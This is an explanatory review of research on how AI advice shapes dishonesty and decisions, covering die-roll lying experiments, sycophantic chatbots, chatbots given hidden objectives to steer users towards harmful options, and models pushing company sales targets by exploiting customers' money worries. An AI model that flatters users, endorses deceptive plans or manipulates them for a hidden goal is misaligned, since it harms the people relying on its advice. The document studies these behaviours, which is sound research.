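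Evaluators spent an average of 5.41 points punishing a selfish choice made without advice. They spent 4.34 points if the decision-maker had received advice to be selfish, and 6.12 if the decision-maker had ignored advice to be generous. Advice to be selfish reduced the punishment by about a fifth, which saved the decision-maker roughly 13 pence. The saving was almost identical for AI and human advice.

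The evaluators never read the advice and knew only who or what had written it and which option it recommended, so the recommendation alone was enough for them to show some leniency. Part of this leniency was a general preference for people who follow advice, since evaluators also punished generous decision-makers less when they followed advice than when they defied it. But following advice reduced punishment by only 0.50 points for generous choices, compared with 1.78 points for selfish ones.

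These experiments show that advice works as an excuse to other people. In the die-roll task, nobody could identify or punish a liar, so advice could work as an excuse only by easing the liar's own conscience.

### A sign of what others approve of or do

People often look to others to decide how to behave. Psychologists distinguish the injunctive norm, what people think others approve of, from the descriptive norm, what they think others do. Advice to lie could change both, because it shows that the adviser finds lying acceptable and perhaps normal.

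After reporting their die roll, participants rated how appropriate, common and justifiable it is to report a higher number than the one rolled. The table shows the averages on a scale from 0 to 100. The two advice columns cover people who knew the source of their advice.

| Rating of over-reporting | No advice | Advice to be honest | Advice to lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Socially appropriate | 24.65 | 25.99 | 33.93 |
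| Common | 65.98 | 66.74 | 76.02 |
| Justifiable | 29.41 | 28.45 | 40.96 |

Advice to lie raised all three ratings by about 8 to 13 points compared with advice to be honest. Readers of advice to lie still considered over-reporting more inappropriate than appropriate, and mostly thought of it as something many people do but should not.

Leib and colleagues found that AI and human advice changed these ratings by similar amounts, so the ratings provide no evidence that people see an AI as speaking for many others.

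An experiment without AI suggests that norms may matter most when others are watching. In *Social and Moral Norms in Allocation Choices in the Laboratory*, Schram and Charness (2013) had participants choose one of six ways to divide money among three people. Some first received advice from peers who had nothing to gain, and some knew that their choice would be made public. The advice made people considerably less selfish, but only when the choice was public. Schram and Charness conclude that the advice worked because people expected others' disapproval, not because it changed what they privately felt they ought to do.

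Fear of disapproval cannot explain why advice to lie affected die-roll reports, since nobody could tell which reports were false. People may need an audience before they follow advice that costs them money, as the peers' advice did, but follow advice to lie without one because it earns them money.

### How much the ratings explain

Leib and colleagues also tested how much of the advice's effect these ratings account for. They used a regression, which estimates how much each factor adds to the reported number when the other factors stay the same. Among people who read AI advice without knowing its source, those advised to lie reported 0.590 points more than those advised to be honest. When the researchers added the three ratings and a fourth about responsibility, the difference fell to 0.396 points. The ratings therefore account statistically for about a third of the effect.

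The published figures also show roughly how much each rating contributes. In these groups, the ratings of appropriateness, prevalence and justifiability were each about 12 points higher after advice to lie. Other things equal, a person who found lying 12 points more justifiable reported about 0.10 points more. The corresponding figures are 0.07 for prevalence and 0.02 for appropriateness, the second of which is too small to distinguish from zero. Responsibility adds almost nothing, and the other three ratings together add 0.19, which matches the fall from 0.590 to 0.396.

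Participants answered the questions about how justifiable and common lying is after they had reported their roll. Someone who has just claimed a false six has a good reason to call lying justifiable and common, so the answers don't establish that advice leads people to see lying that way and to lie more as a result.

Adding the ratings to the regression could shrink the estimated effect of the advice even if the ratings played no part in causing that effect. If the advice worked in some other way, and people who lied then adjusted their ratings to excuse themselves, the ratings would still be higher after advice to lie and would still go with higher reports. Random assignment does not solve this problem, because the researchers randomly assigned the advice but not the opinions. People who find lying easy to justify may also lie more whatever they read.

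After-the-fact justification probably does not explain the whole 12-point gap. If each extra lie added two points to a report, the advice led about 30% of readers to lie (0.59 ÷ 2). Those readers would each have had to raise their ratings by about 40 points to move the group's average by 12. That is a large change, so the advice probably also affected the ratings of some readers it did not lead to lie. These readers may have repeated what they had just read.

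### Responsibility shared with the adviser

When two people make a decision together, each can feel less to blame for it. Leib and colleagues cite research in which people shared responsibility for harmful outcomes with others and, more recently, with AI systems. *Intermediation Reduces Punishment (and Reward)* (Coffman, 2011) found that observers punished people less for keeping money from a poorer player when the transaction went through an intermediary, even when the intermediary was completely passive.

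The survey does not support the idea that people act on advice to lie because they share responsibility with the adviser. On average, participants held themselves more responsible than the adviser. Their mean answer was 27.59 on a scale where 0 means that the participant is fully responsible, 50 that both are equally responsible and 100 that the adviser is fully responsible. The mean was 28.27 for AI advisers and 26.94 for human ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People who assigned more responsibility to the adviser did not report noticeably higher numbers, as they would if sharing responsibility led them to lie more.

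Advice to lie also did not shift much more responsibility to the adviser than advice to be honest did. Among people who read AI advice without knowing its source, the average responsibility assigned to the adviser was 26 after advice to lie and 24 after advice to be honest. This comparison is weak because people who reported honestly had no blame to share. If a third of readers lied and each assigned the adviser an extra ten points of responsibility, the group average would rise by only about three points, too little for the experiment to detect.

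Observers in the punishment experiment also held decision-makers mainly responsible. When someone had followed advice to be selfish, observers put the adviser's share of responsibility at 37.8 for a human and 35.7 for an AI. Leib and colleagues suggest that people see an AI as less capable of real coercion because it lacks intent. But the difference is only two points, comes from an exploratory analysis, and did not appear in how observers punished.

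People may care more about this when they choose an adviser. The same paper cites a study in which experienced managers who wanted to share responsibility for a decision preferred human advice to algorithmic advice. Die-roll participants could not choose their adviser. They also entered the number themselves, which leaves less room to offload responsibility than handing the whole task to a machine. The Max Planck Society's *Artificial Intelligence promotes dishonesty* discusses that use of AI.

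### Persuasion by argument

People might also follow a chatbot because its reasons are convincing. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT’s advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, tested this with two of the ChatGPT answers from their 2023 trolley experiment, one for sacrificing a person to save five and one against. They made a second version of each answer that kept the recommendation word for word but left out the arguments for it.

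In the experiment, 1,269 people in the United States judged whether it is right to push a stranger off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley. Each first read one of the answers, which the researchers attributed either to ChatGPT or to "a moral advisor". The table shows how many endorsed the sacrifice.

| Stated source | Recommendation | With an argument | Without an argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Sacrifice one person | 70% | 77% |
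| ChatGPT | Do not sacrifice anyone | 27% | 23% |
| Moral adviser | Sacrifice one person | 75% | 78% |
| Moral adviser | Do not sacrifice anyone | 18% | 19% |

The recommendation strongly affected people's choices, but adding arguments did not noticeably strengthen its effect. When people believed that the advice came from ChatGPT, the gap between those advised for and against the sacrifice was 43 percentage points with arguments and 54 without. The smaller gap with arguments could be due to chance, but the data are consistent with arguments adding at most about three points. For the moral adviser, the gap was 57 points with arguments and 59 without, and arguments could have added at most about 11 points.

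The result may not hold for every moral decision. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026) reports that AI recommendations that gave reasons influenced moral judgements about as much as social pressure from humans did, while recommendations without reasons had less influence.

Reasons can also matter when following advice costs people money. In *Do the Right Thing*, Dal Bó and Dal Bó (2009) studied a game in which players decide how much of their money to contribute to a group. Players contributed more after a message that gave a moral reason to do so, such as the golden rule, than after a plain recommendation or no message, but the effect soon faded. People may need a good reason to give up money but hardly any reason to take it, as one would expect if advice to lie works as an excuse.

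Nobody has run the same test on advice to lie. Most of the die-roll texts mixed a recommendation with some reasoning, so it is unclear how much of their effect came from the reasoning. The arguments were also weak, since many only repeated what readers already knew. One AI text added that lying would not hurt anyone, which is closer to an excuse than to information.

### Relief from a hard choice

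Krügel and colleagues attribute their result to the difficulty of the dilemma. Both options are bad and choosing between them is distressing, so people welcome any advice that tells them which to choose. Afterwards, they look for a respectable reason for having followed it.

Their evidence for the second step comes from ratings that participants gave after making their judgement. People who had followed a recommendation that came with an argument rated its plausibility at 4.31 out of 6 if they thought it came from ChatGPT, but rated the same text at 3.79 if they thought it came from a moral adviser. They also rated ChatGPT lower on moral authority than the moral adviser (2.79 against 3.19). Krügel and colleagues suggest that people who could not defend their judgement by pointing to the adviser's authority compensated by finding the advice more plausible.

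That is possible, but people may also have expected less of a chatbot and rated its answer more generously when it made sense. Participants found advice with an argument clearly more plausible than advice without one, but followed it no more often. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports a similar gap between how people see an AI's advice and how much it influences them.

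The evidence for relief is indirect, because Krügel and colleagues did not measure how distressed people were or compare hard choices with easy ones. Participants may also have taken a bare recommendation as a sign of what others consider right, or simply gone along with the only suggestion they were given.

A temptation to lie for money differs from a moral dilemma. In the trolley experiment, participants gained nothing from either answer, and thoughtful people disagree about whether to push the stranger. Die-roll players mostly agreed that over-reporting was inappropriate, so their difficulty was giving up the money rather than working out what was right. The trolley experiment also measured moral judgements, which may respond to advice differently from paid behaviour.

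In the die-roll task, only advice to lie had a measurable effect, which suggests that people followed it more out of temptation than indecision. If they had wanted someone to decide for them, advice should have worked in both directions, as it did in the trolley experiment. But there was little lying left for advice to be honest to prevent, which could also explain why that advice had no measurable effect.

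### An experiment that could separate the explanations

Researchers could adapt the die-roll task by splitting the advice into its parts and giving each group only some of them. The table shows one way to do this. Another group would read nothing.

| What participants read | What the result would show |
|---|---|
| A plain recommendation to report a higher number | How much advice achieves without any reasons |
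| The same recommendation with arguments | Whether arguments add anything |
| A true statement about how common earlier participants thought over-reporting was, with no recommendation | Whether a signal about other people is enough |
| The plain recommendation, which participants know a computer picked at random from "report a higher number" and "report the true number" | Whether advice works even when it reveals nobody's opinion |
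| The plain recommendation, with a reminder that the participant alone is responsible for the report | Whether removing shared responsibility weakens the advice |

The random recommendation would be the most revealing because it contains no argument and no information about what anyone approves of or does. If it still increased lying, people would probably be using it as an excuse. A lack of effect would be harder to interpret, since some people may need an excuse to come from an adviser who sincerely recommends lying.

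To deal with the timing of the survey, another group should read the advice and rate how common and justifiable lying is without playing the game, so that they have no lie to defend. If advice to lie raised their ratings as much as it raised the players', after-the-fact justification could not be the main reason for the increase.

People may follow advice to lie because it spares them a hard choice. Testing this requires a separate experiment in which participants can pay a few pence for advice before they report. Those who want an excuse should pay only for advice to lie, while those who want the decision settled should also pay for advice when they do not know whether it will favour lying or honesty.

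If removing one part of the advice halved its effect, researchers would need roughly 400 people per group, about twice as many as in the 2023 experiment, to have an 80% chance of detecting the change.

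## Advice given in conversation by current chatbots

Participants in the die-roll experiments read one short text from GPT-J, whereas people can hold a conversation with a current chatbot. Results from experiments with real conversations vary widely, and the main reason seems to be the instructions researchers gave the chatbot. Chatbots with ordinary instructions changed people's decisions little or made them more moderate. When researchers told a chatbot to steer people, their judgements and stated preferences shifted much more. No published experiment appears to have had a chatbot encourage people to lie for money.

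### Chatbots with ordinary instructions

A common worry about sycophancy is that someone half inclined to cheat will mention it to a chatbot, read that the idea sounds reasonable, and become more inclined to do it. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) tested whether talking to a chatbot pushes people further in the direction they already favour. The study used 1,510 American participants and 30 decision tasks from earlier research, such as sharing money with a stranger, investing savings and deciding how much tedious work to do for pay. Most tasks involved real money.

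Each participant did ten of the tasks, in three steps:

1. The participant read about the decision and said which way they were leaning, for example towards sending the stranger a substantial amount or towards sending little or nothing.
2. In about a third of the tasks, the participant went straight to the decision. In the others, they first talked to a chatbot, either GPT-4o or GPT-5.2, for about three minutes. A ready-made opening message, which they could edit, described the task and their leaning.
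3. The participant made the final decision.

The baseline chatbot, whose instructions imitated the style of products like ChatGPT, was sycophantic. On average, 62% of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning.

Conlon and Schwardmann measured the effect by comparing the average choices of people who had leaned in opposite directions. They divided the gap by the standard deviation of choices in that task among people who had not used the chatbot, so that results in dollars, hours and percentages could be compared. Without a conversation, the two groups ended up 1.03 standard deviations apart. A conversation with the baseline chatbot shrank the gap by 0.22 standard deviations, or about a fifth. People who had leaned towards a higher number chose 0.11 standard deviations lower than they otherwise would have, and those who had leaned towards a lower number chose 0.10 higher.

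Some of this comes from three tasks with only two options, where people who already favour an option cannot move further towards it. When Conlon and Schwardmann replaced those choices with participants' ratings of their confidence in one option, the estimate fell to 0.13.

They think the chatbot moderated people's choices by telling them things they had overlooked. Someone who leans one way has probably given less thought to the reasons against it, and the chatbot raises some of those reasons even if most of its points support the user. In tasks with a correct answer, the conversations also reduced people's errors by 0.12 standard deviations.

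None of the 30 tasks involved lying. The closest was a disclosure game, in which the participant knew a number and decided whether to reveal it to another player, who then had to guess it. Participants earned more if the guess was high, so hiding a low number could increase their earnings, but they could not report a false number. In a tax task, people calculated a hypothetical taxpayer's bill rather than declaring their own income.

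Conlon and Schwardmann found that chatbots made people's choices more moderate, with no significant difference between the moral tasks, such as sharing money, and the others. If the same held for lying, people leaning towards a lie would lie less after talking to an ordinary chatbot, while people leaning towards honesty would lie slightly more, so the average amount of lying might barely change.

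Conlon and Schwardmann asked 249 researchers who study such questions to predict the result, and 82% expected a sycophantic chatbot to push the two sides further apart. Only 10% expected the gap to shrink by as much as it did.

### The effect of more sycophancy

Conlon and Schwardmann also tested a more sycophantic version of the chatbot by adding an instruction to help users feel confident in their leaning and their reasons for it. The share of supporting considerations rose from 62% to 77%.

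With this version, the gap between the two sides was 0.03 standard deviations smaller than without a conversation (uncertainty range: 0.10 smaller to 0.04 larger), a difference that could easily be due to chance. The extra sycophancy therefore removed most or all of the moderating effect, but it did not noticeably push people beyond where they would have ended up alone. So sycophancy does influence decisions, but at ordinary levels the useful content of the advice seems to outweigh it.

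This conclusion would matter less if the baseline chatbot were unusually restrained, so Conlon and Schwardmann sent their standard opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies and scored the first replies. Every model raised more supporting than opposing considerations. About 65% were less sycophantic than the baseline chatbot, and none was as sycophantic as the more sycophantic version. The scores showed no clear upward trend after 2024. However, a first reply may not predict how a model behaves an hour into a conversation about something personal, and participants in the experiment talked for four minutes at most.

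*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) seems at first to contradict this. In the study, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot instructed either to be sycophantic or not to be. People who talked to the sycophantic one rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and were about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

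But Cheng and colleagues compared two chatbots with each other and had no group that decided without one, so the sycophantic chatbot may have made people less willing to apologise, the other may have made them more willing, or both. Conlon and Schwardmann also found a clear difference between their two chatbots, even though neither left people further apart than having no conversation did. The outcomes also differ, because Cheng and colleagues asked what people intended to do. Conlon and Schwardmann acknowledge that sycophancy may matter more when people are defending their own past conduct than when they are choosing an investment.

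### Conversations about a donation

In the donation experiment described earlier, people decided how much of a possible £97 lottery prize to give to a malaria charity. The AI's instructions described the decision and asked it to stay on topic, but did not specify what to recommend. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* reports average donations of £30.40 without advice, £28.30 after talking to a person and £25.80 after talking to the AI. None of the differences was statistically significant.

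That is only weak evidence that the AI had no effect, since the data are about 2.4 times as likely if AI advice makes no difference as if it makes one. The uncertainty range for the effect runs from roughly £10 less to £1 more in donations, so the AI could have reduced donations by up to a third but is unlikely to have raised them by much.

Participants found the AI much more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers. The AI wrote about 525 words per conversation, while human advisers wrote 65. It was also more sycophantic, affirming the user's plan in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers.

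Yet when the AI and human advisers suggested an amount, their averages were almost the same, at £36.70 for the AI and £35.90 for the humans. When the researchers put the same decision to the model with no user involved, it gave the full £97 to charity all 20 times. In conversation it evidently adapted to what the user wanted, and users have little reason to change a plan when their adviser goes along with it.

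A chatbot may have some influence even when it has instructions to take no side. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) describes an experiment in which people talked through dilemmas with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. The models had instructions not to promote any values or recommend an action, but the study still reports a temporary shift in people's priorities towards more personal concerns. It measured values, and this shift may not change how people act when money is at stake.

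### Chatbots told to change moral judgements

In other experiments, researchers gave the chatbot a position to argue for. For *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), Teng, Zhong and colleagues asked 53 young adults in Hong Kong to rate how immoral various acts were on a scale from one to nine. In one scenario, a manager promotes a relative who performs poorly. Each participant then discussed four scenarios with a chatbot that tried to change their rating and four with a control chatbot that kept to non-moral matters.

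The chatbot tried to lower the first rating if it was above five and raise it if it was below five. If the rating was exactly five, the chatbot argued in a randomly chosen direction.

| Chatbot's aim | People | Before | Right after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make the judgement more lenient | 47 | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Make the judgement stricter | 26 | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |

Ratings moved in both directions and had not moved back after two weeks. Average ratings of the control scenarios barely changed. Participants found the two chatbots about equally likeable and convincing. Teng and colleagues take this as a sign that people did not notice the attempt to influence them, but do not appear to have asked participants directly.

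A more serious problem with the design is regression to the mean. Any rating depends partly on chance, such as the person's mood or a misread detail. Someone who gives an unusually high rating will therefore tend to give a lower one next time, even if nobody tries to persuade them, and an unusually low rating will tend to rise. Because the chatbot always argued for lowering high ratings and raising low ones, chance alone would move ratings in the direction it argued for.

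The control scenarios do not rule out regression to the mean. They included both high and low first ratings, so upward and downward drift would largely cancel out in the average. The fact that the changes lasted does not rule it out either, since there is no reason to expect a fluke rating to recur. The pattern in the table also resembles regression, because first ratings averaged about six and the low ratings, which started further from that average than the high ones, moved further towards it.

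Teng and colleagues report that additional analyses ruled out regression to the mean. A more convincing test would randomly assign the chatbot's direction for every scenario. Until then, the experiment is suggestive evidence that a short conversation can change moral judgements, and the size of the change is uncertain.

It also provides little evidence about what people would do. Teng and colleagues did not measure behaviour, and someone who comes to see nepotism as slightly less immoral will not necessarily hire a relative. Even ratings of how severely the wrongdoer should be punished did not consistently shift in the direction the chatbot was meant to push them.

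### Chatbots with hidden objectives

The largest shifts come from an experiment in which the chatbot secretly worked against the user. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025), 233 people considered either purchases, such as a fitness tracker, or emotional problems, such as a conflict with a close friend. Each scenario came with a prewritten request from an imaginary user and four options, one that fit best and three designed to be harmful in some way. One of the fitness trackers was probably a scam, and another had a low price but an expensive subscription.

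Participants rated the options, exchanged at least ten messages with a version of GPT-4o, and rated them again. The researchers had randomly assigned them one of three versions:

- A neutral version had instructions to serve the user's interests.
- A manipulative version had a hidden scoring rule, which awarded 100 points if the user came to prefer one particular harmful option, 50 for another harmful option and none for the best one.
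- A third version had the same scoring rule and a list of psychological tactics, such as causing guilt or inventing facts.

All three also had a profile of the participant's personality.

In the emotional scenarios, about 42% of the ratings shifted to a harmful option after a conversation with either manipulative version, compared with 13% after the neutral one. In the purchases, about 60% shifted with the manipulative versions. The figure for the neutral version is 36% in the paper's abstract and 28% in its results section, but the difference is large either way.

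A later version appeared in the journal *PNAS* in September 2026. According to Nonalgorithmic's blog post about the published paper, *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026), the paper estimated shifts towards worse options of up to 38 percentage points for purchases and up to 20 points for emotional problems.

Most people did not seem to mind the manipulation. In the purchase scenarios, 87% of those who used the manipulative version called it helpful, as did 79% of those whose chatbot also had the list of tactics, compared with 97.5% of those who used the neutral version. Some people became suspicious without being asked about it, including 29% of those who shopped with the version that had the tactics. The list did not reliably increase the harm, so an objective that conflicted with the user's interests was enough to cause it.

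These results show people being misled more than being persuaded to be dishonest. The products were fictional and unbranded, and participants had little to go on besides a short description and the chatbot. The purchases were imaginary, so participants had nothing to gain or lose by picking the wrong fitness tracker. A chatbot that is good at misrepresenting products would have much less opportunity to mislead people in the die-roll task, where they already know the facts.

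*The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) studied hidden objectives on a larger scale, with 1,035 people in the United States and Britain. Participants picked an everyday question, such as whether to start investing, and discussed it with GPT-4o over five to ten rounds. Some chatbots had a hidden objective that served their owner, such as promoting risky investments, while others had one meant to benefit the user. Before and after the conversation, participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with a related statement, for example that investing more money is generally beneficial even when the risk is high.

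Shen and colleagues then tried several existing methods for detecting manipulative language on the conversations, but the results did not correlate with how much people's beliefs had changed. Language models' direct predictions of the change were better, with correlations of about 0.3 to 0.5, which still leaves at least three quarters of the variation unexplained. The detection methods' failure fits Sabour and colleagues' finding that manipulation tactics added little. It also means that a company cannot judge how strongly its chatbot influences people just by searching transcripts for manipulative phrases.

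### Why the results differ

The table compares the experiments that tested the effect of a conversation on a decision or judgement.

| Experiment | What the chatbot was told to do | What the researchers measured | Real money | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conlon and Schwardmann, baseline | Chat as usual | Choices | In most tasks | More moderate choices |
| Conlon and Schwardmann, more sycophantic | Support the user's leaning | Choices | In most tasks | No detectable change |
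| *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* | Discuss the donation | Donations | Yes | No detectable change |
| Cheng and colleagues | Agree with the user, or not | Intentions | No | Less willingness to make amends with the agreeable chatbot |
| Teng and colleagues | Change a moral judgement | Moral ratings | No | Ratings moved as intended |
| Sabour and colleagues | Secretly promote a worse option | Stated preferences | No | Large shifts to worse options |

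The chatbot's instructions matter a great deal. Sabour and colleagues used the same model throughout and randomly assigned people to its versions, so the difference in their results must come from the instructions. The instructions also determine the direction of any influence. A chatbot with no objective of its own mostly reflects the user's wishes, as in the donation experiment, and the effects on different users can cancel out.

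The experiments in the table are harder to compare with each other, because the ones with the strongest steering were also the ones with no money at stake. Their large shifts could reflect the instructions or how easy it is to change a rating. In the index-fund experiment, participants chose with real money and a chatbot that promoted the worse fund still misled many of them, so steering can clearly affect paid decisions.

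Chatbots' advice may affect people's actions less than their opinions. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) measured both, comparing a control group with people who talked to a model explicitly instructed to manipulate them. On financial topics, the manipulated group had 4.8 times the control group's odds of strengthening their beliefs, but only 1.5 times the odds of acting on the advice with money. If half the control group had done each of these things, the shares in the manipulated group would have been 83% and 60%. On public policy, beliefs did change, but the effect on acting with money was smaller and could be due to chance. On health, there was no clear effect on either strengthening beliefs or acting with money.

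So a study that measures only opinions could greatly overstate what a chatbot would get people to do. The gap varied so much from one topic to another that researchers can't correct other results by a fixed amount.

Whether the user gains from following the advice probably matters too, but there is little evidence from conversations. The AI in the donation experiment often suggested giving more than people eventually gave, and following its advice would have cost them money. Investors in the index-fund experiment lost money without realising it. Dishonesty-promoting advice is effective in the die-roll task because people know both that the act is wrong and that it pays, and both conversation experiments lacked this combination.

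Conlon and Schwardmann come closest to testing this, with tasks such as sharing money, in which a selfish participant could treat the chatbot's agreement as permission to keep more. On average, the baseline chatbot did not push people further towards their leanings in moral tasks. This is some evidence against the idea that people readily use any agreement from a chatbot as an excuse. But people need less of an excuse to keep money that the rules allow them to keep than they do to lie.

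### Encouraging lies in conversation

A die-roll experiment with a chatbot would be easy to run, since participants would only have to talk to it before reporting their roll. Without such an experiment, it is unclear whether a chatbot's advice would have a larger or smaller effect than GPT-J's short texts, and there are reasons to expect either.

A conversation would let the chatbot respond to a participant's doubts, and Leib and colleagues expected tailored advice to be more corrupting. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that gives some idea of how much tailoring might add. In it, 2,302 people in Britain talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes, most of them about their health, career or relationships. When the model had personal information about the user, 77.7% said two to three weeks later that they had followed its advice, compared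 with 73.6% when it did not. The increase was modest, and the advice was meant to help users rather than corrupt them.

Better arguments might also make people more likely to follow the advice. GPT-J's reasoning was poor, and *Tailored to you* (2026) notes that in the experiment by Landes and colleagues, people seldom adopted an AI's moral advice when it was badly justified. However, removing the arguments from ChatGPT's advice on the trolley problem did not make the advice less effective.

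A conversation could even weaken the effect. Participants can read a short text without responding, but in a chat about whether to lie they have to put the temptation into words, which might make them think harder about it. They could also object to the advice, and an ordinary chatbot would probably start agreeing with them.

### People who ask for advice

In nearly all of these experiments, the researchers decided who would get advice, whereas people outside the laboratory choose whether to ask for it. Luettgau and colleagues cite surveys and usage data suggesting that up to 20% of chatbot users regularly ask for personal advice. No study seems to have measured how many ask whether to do something dishonest, or who they are.

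It is also unclear how often people act on the advice they ask for. In the trial by Luettgau and colleagues, 75.6% of those who had discussed a personal problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice, as did 59.5% of a comparison group that had only chatted about hobbies. The 16-point difference is the better measure of what the advice-giving conversations added. Both figures are self-reported, and participants chose the topic but not whether to talk to the chatbot.

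People who ask a chatbot whether to do something dishonest may also be inclined to do it already. In an invented example, 100 people ask whether to pad an expense claim, and 60 of them would do it without any advice. A chatbot that encouraged everyone could corrupt only the other 40, and persuading 12 of them would raise the number of padded claims from 60 to 72. A chatbot that discouraged everyone could prevent 12 padded claims by persuading just one in five of the 60. Honest advice could therefore change the behaviour of a larger share of people than it could in the die-roll experiments.

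The limited evidence on who asks chatbots for advice is mixed. Conlon and Schwardmann asked participants before each decision whether they would rather talk to a chatbot about that task or save the conversation for a later one. Participants wanted to talk less often about moral tasks than about others, and more often about complicated tasks and those with a correct answer. They seem to have wanted help working things out more than moral guidance. In the donation experiment, however, people given an adviser asked the AI more ethical questions than they asked a human. The research on credit card debt also suggested that people who feel ashamed of a problem may prefer to take it to a machine.

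Researchers can measure how advice affects the people who seek it by asking everyone whether they want advice, then providing it at random regardless of their answer. They can then compare people who wanted advice and got it with people who wanted it but did not get it. Conlon and Schwardmann used a version of this method and found that, if anything, the chatbot moderated choices more in the tasks where people had wanted to talk to it. Nobody appears to have used this method to study decisions about whether to lie.

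## Whether AI systems in use encourage or carry out dishonesty

The harm from advice that encourages dishonesty depends on how often people receive it and how they respond. The die-roll experiments measured only the response, because Leib and colleagues trained GPT-J to encourage lying. Its advice made people who had not rolled a six about 14 percentage points more likely to claim one. If the same effect held among 10,000 people who could gain from a lie, about 14 more people would lie if a chatbot encouraged 100 of them to, and about 700 more if it encouraged 5,000.

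Nobody knows which of these figures is more accurate. No published study seems to have measured how often chatbots encourage dishonesty in real conversations about money, work or relationships. Researchers have instead asked the models prepared questions and scored the answers.

Companies don't normally train chatbots to recommend lying, so such advice is more likely to arise in other ways. A user may want approval for a dishonest plan, or the company that runs the chatbot may profit from misleading its customers. A model may also be pursuing a goal, such as sales, that deception helps it achieve, even though nobody told it to deceive.

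### What models recommend when nobody pushes them

*Think Before You Lie* (Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2026) came closest to measuring dishonest advice directly. The researchers gave models everyday dilemmas with one honest and one dishonest option and asked which to choose. In one, a manager praises the user for a colleague's analysis, and correcting the mistake would cost the user a raise. The researchers varied the raise from $1,000 to $100,000.

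When the models had to answer immediately, they favoured the honest option about 80% of the time, and less often when honesty required a greater sacrifice. In the remaining cases, they favoured dishonest options such as accepting undeserved praise or exploiting a bug to win a match.

Step-by-step reasoning made the models more honest. Yuan and colleagues had them write between one and 64 sentences of deliberation before choosing, and longer deliberation generally produced more honest recommendations. Gemini 3 Flash, the most advanced model they tested, also became more honest when it reasoned, but the amount of reasoning made almost no difference. Deliberation seems to make people less honest, since earlier experiments found them more honest under time pressure.

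To check whether reasoning promotes honesty by turning up good arguments for it, Yuan and colleagues removed the conclusions from samples of one model's reasoning and had another model predict them. The second model correctly identified 97% of the samples that ended in an honest recommendation but only 53% of those that ended in a dishonest one. They conclude that the content of the reasoning cannot fully account for its effect. That seems fair, although the predictions were about 75% correct overall, so the reasoning did carry some information about the outcome.

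One proposal is that dishonest answers are less stable than honest ones. Rewording the question, running it again or adding random noise to the model's internal calculations changed dishonest answers to honest ones far more often than the reverse, and reasoning may have a similar effect. Some of this asymmetry is to be expected, because if a model usually recommends honesty, an occasional dishonest answer is more likely to be a fluke that a second attempt would reverse.

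The 80% figure is a poor guide to what users of current chatbots see. Most of the models tested were small, freely downloadable ones. The models also had to pick one of two options, whereas a chatbot in use can suggest a third option or decline to take sides. In every dilemma, honesty had a downside. But the test shows that a model can recommend dishonesty without any pressure from a user or a company.

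### Users who want approval

People who ask about a dishonest plan often describe it in a way that invites agreement. Cheng and colleagues, whose experiment on apologies appears in the previous section, also tested how 11 models from 2025 responded to such users. They wrote 6,560 statements describing problematic actions in 18 categories, including deception. On average, the models endorsed the action in 47% of the replies that took a clear position.

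A typical model took a clear position on only about 1,400 of the statements, so explicit endorsements made up roughly a tenth of all replies. The true rate of approval is probably higher, since a user may also take a chatbot's help without objection as approval. The 47% covers all 18 categories, so the rate for deception alone could be quite different.

Cheng and colleagues also tested models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged every poster to be at fault, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. *ELEPHANT* (2025), which used the same forum, reports an average of 42%, with individual models ranging from 18% to 65%. Many of these conflicts don't involve lying, and the forum's verdict is not always right. But a model that often sides with people most readers think behaved badly will probably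 go along with some dishonest plans too.

General sycophancy scores don't show which models are most likely to encourage dishonesty. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) notes that ELEPHANT and another test, SycEval, ranked the same models in opposite orders. Gemini was the least sycophantic on ELEPHANT and the most sycophantic on SycEval. SycEval mainly measures whether a model gives in on matters of fact, while ELEPHANT measures whether it supports the user personally. Conlon and Schwardmann's comparison of 54 models instead measured the balance of arguments in a first reply.

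All these tests begin with something the user has already done or proposed. None measures how often a chatbot suggests a lie without being asked, for example by inventing a family emergency for someone who only wants help asking for a day off.

### Companies that profit

A company that puts a chatbot on its website writes the chatbot's system prompt, the standing instructions that customers don't see. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, tested what happens when these instructions contain a sales target. They first asked 15 models to choose between two options in 540 everyday situations and kept the situations in which a model clearly preferred one. They then instructed that model to get the customer to choose the other option.

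In one example, an airline customer who is short of money asks whether to take a $420 refund or a $150 voucher. The model recommended the refund all 20 times when it had no sales target, but with a target it recommended the voucher and gave the customer's tight finances as the reason.

Fourteen of the 15 models promoted the company's option. The exception, OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol, did so in at most 2% of replies. Among the nine freely downloadable models, the share of replies promoting the option rose from 14% without a sales target to 54% with one. The three Gemini models promoted it in 87% to 91% of replies. Twelve models also used customers' distress or money problems to persuade them. In the downloadable models, the sales target increased the use of this tactic by about 10 percentage points more when customers said money was tight than when they said it was no issue.

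Customers may be able to protect themselves in some cases. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) found that a short request from the user stopped 12 models from favouring sponsored products. This did not work for harmful sponsored products, and users have to suspect a problem before they would make the request. Jiang and colleagues tried to detect the behaviour from outside, and their best software recognised exploitative replies with 79% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Tools like this could eventually help measure how common such advice is on real websites.

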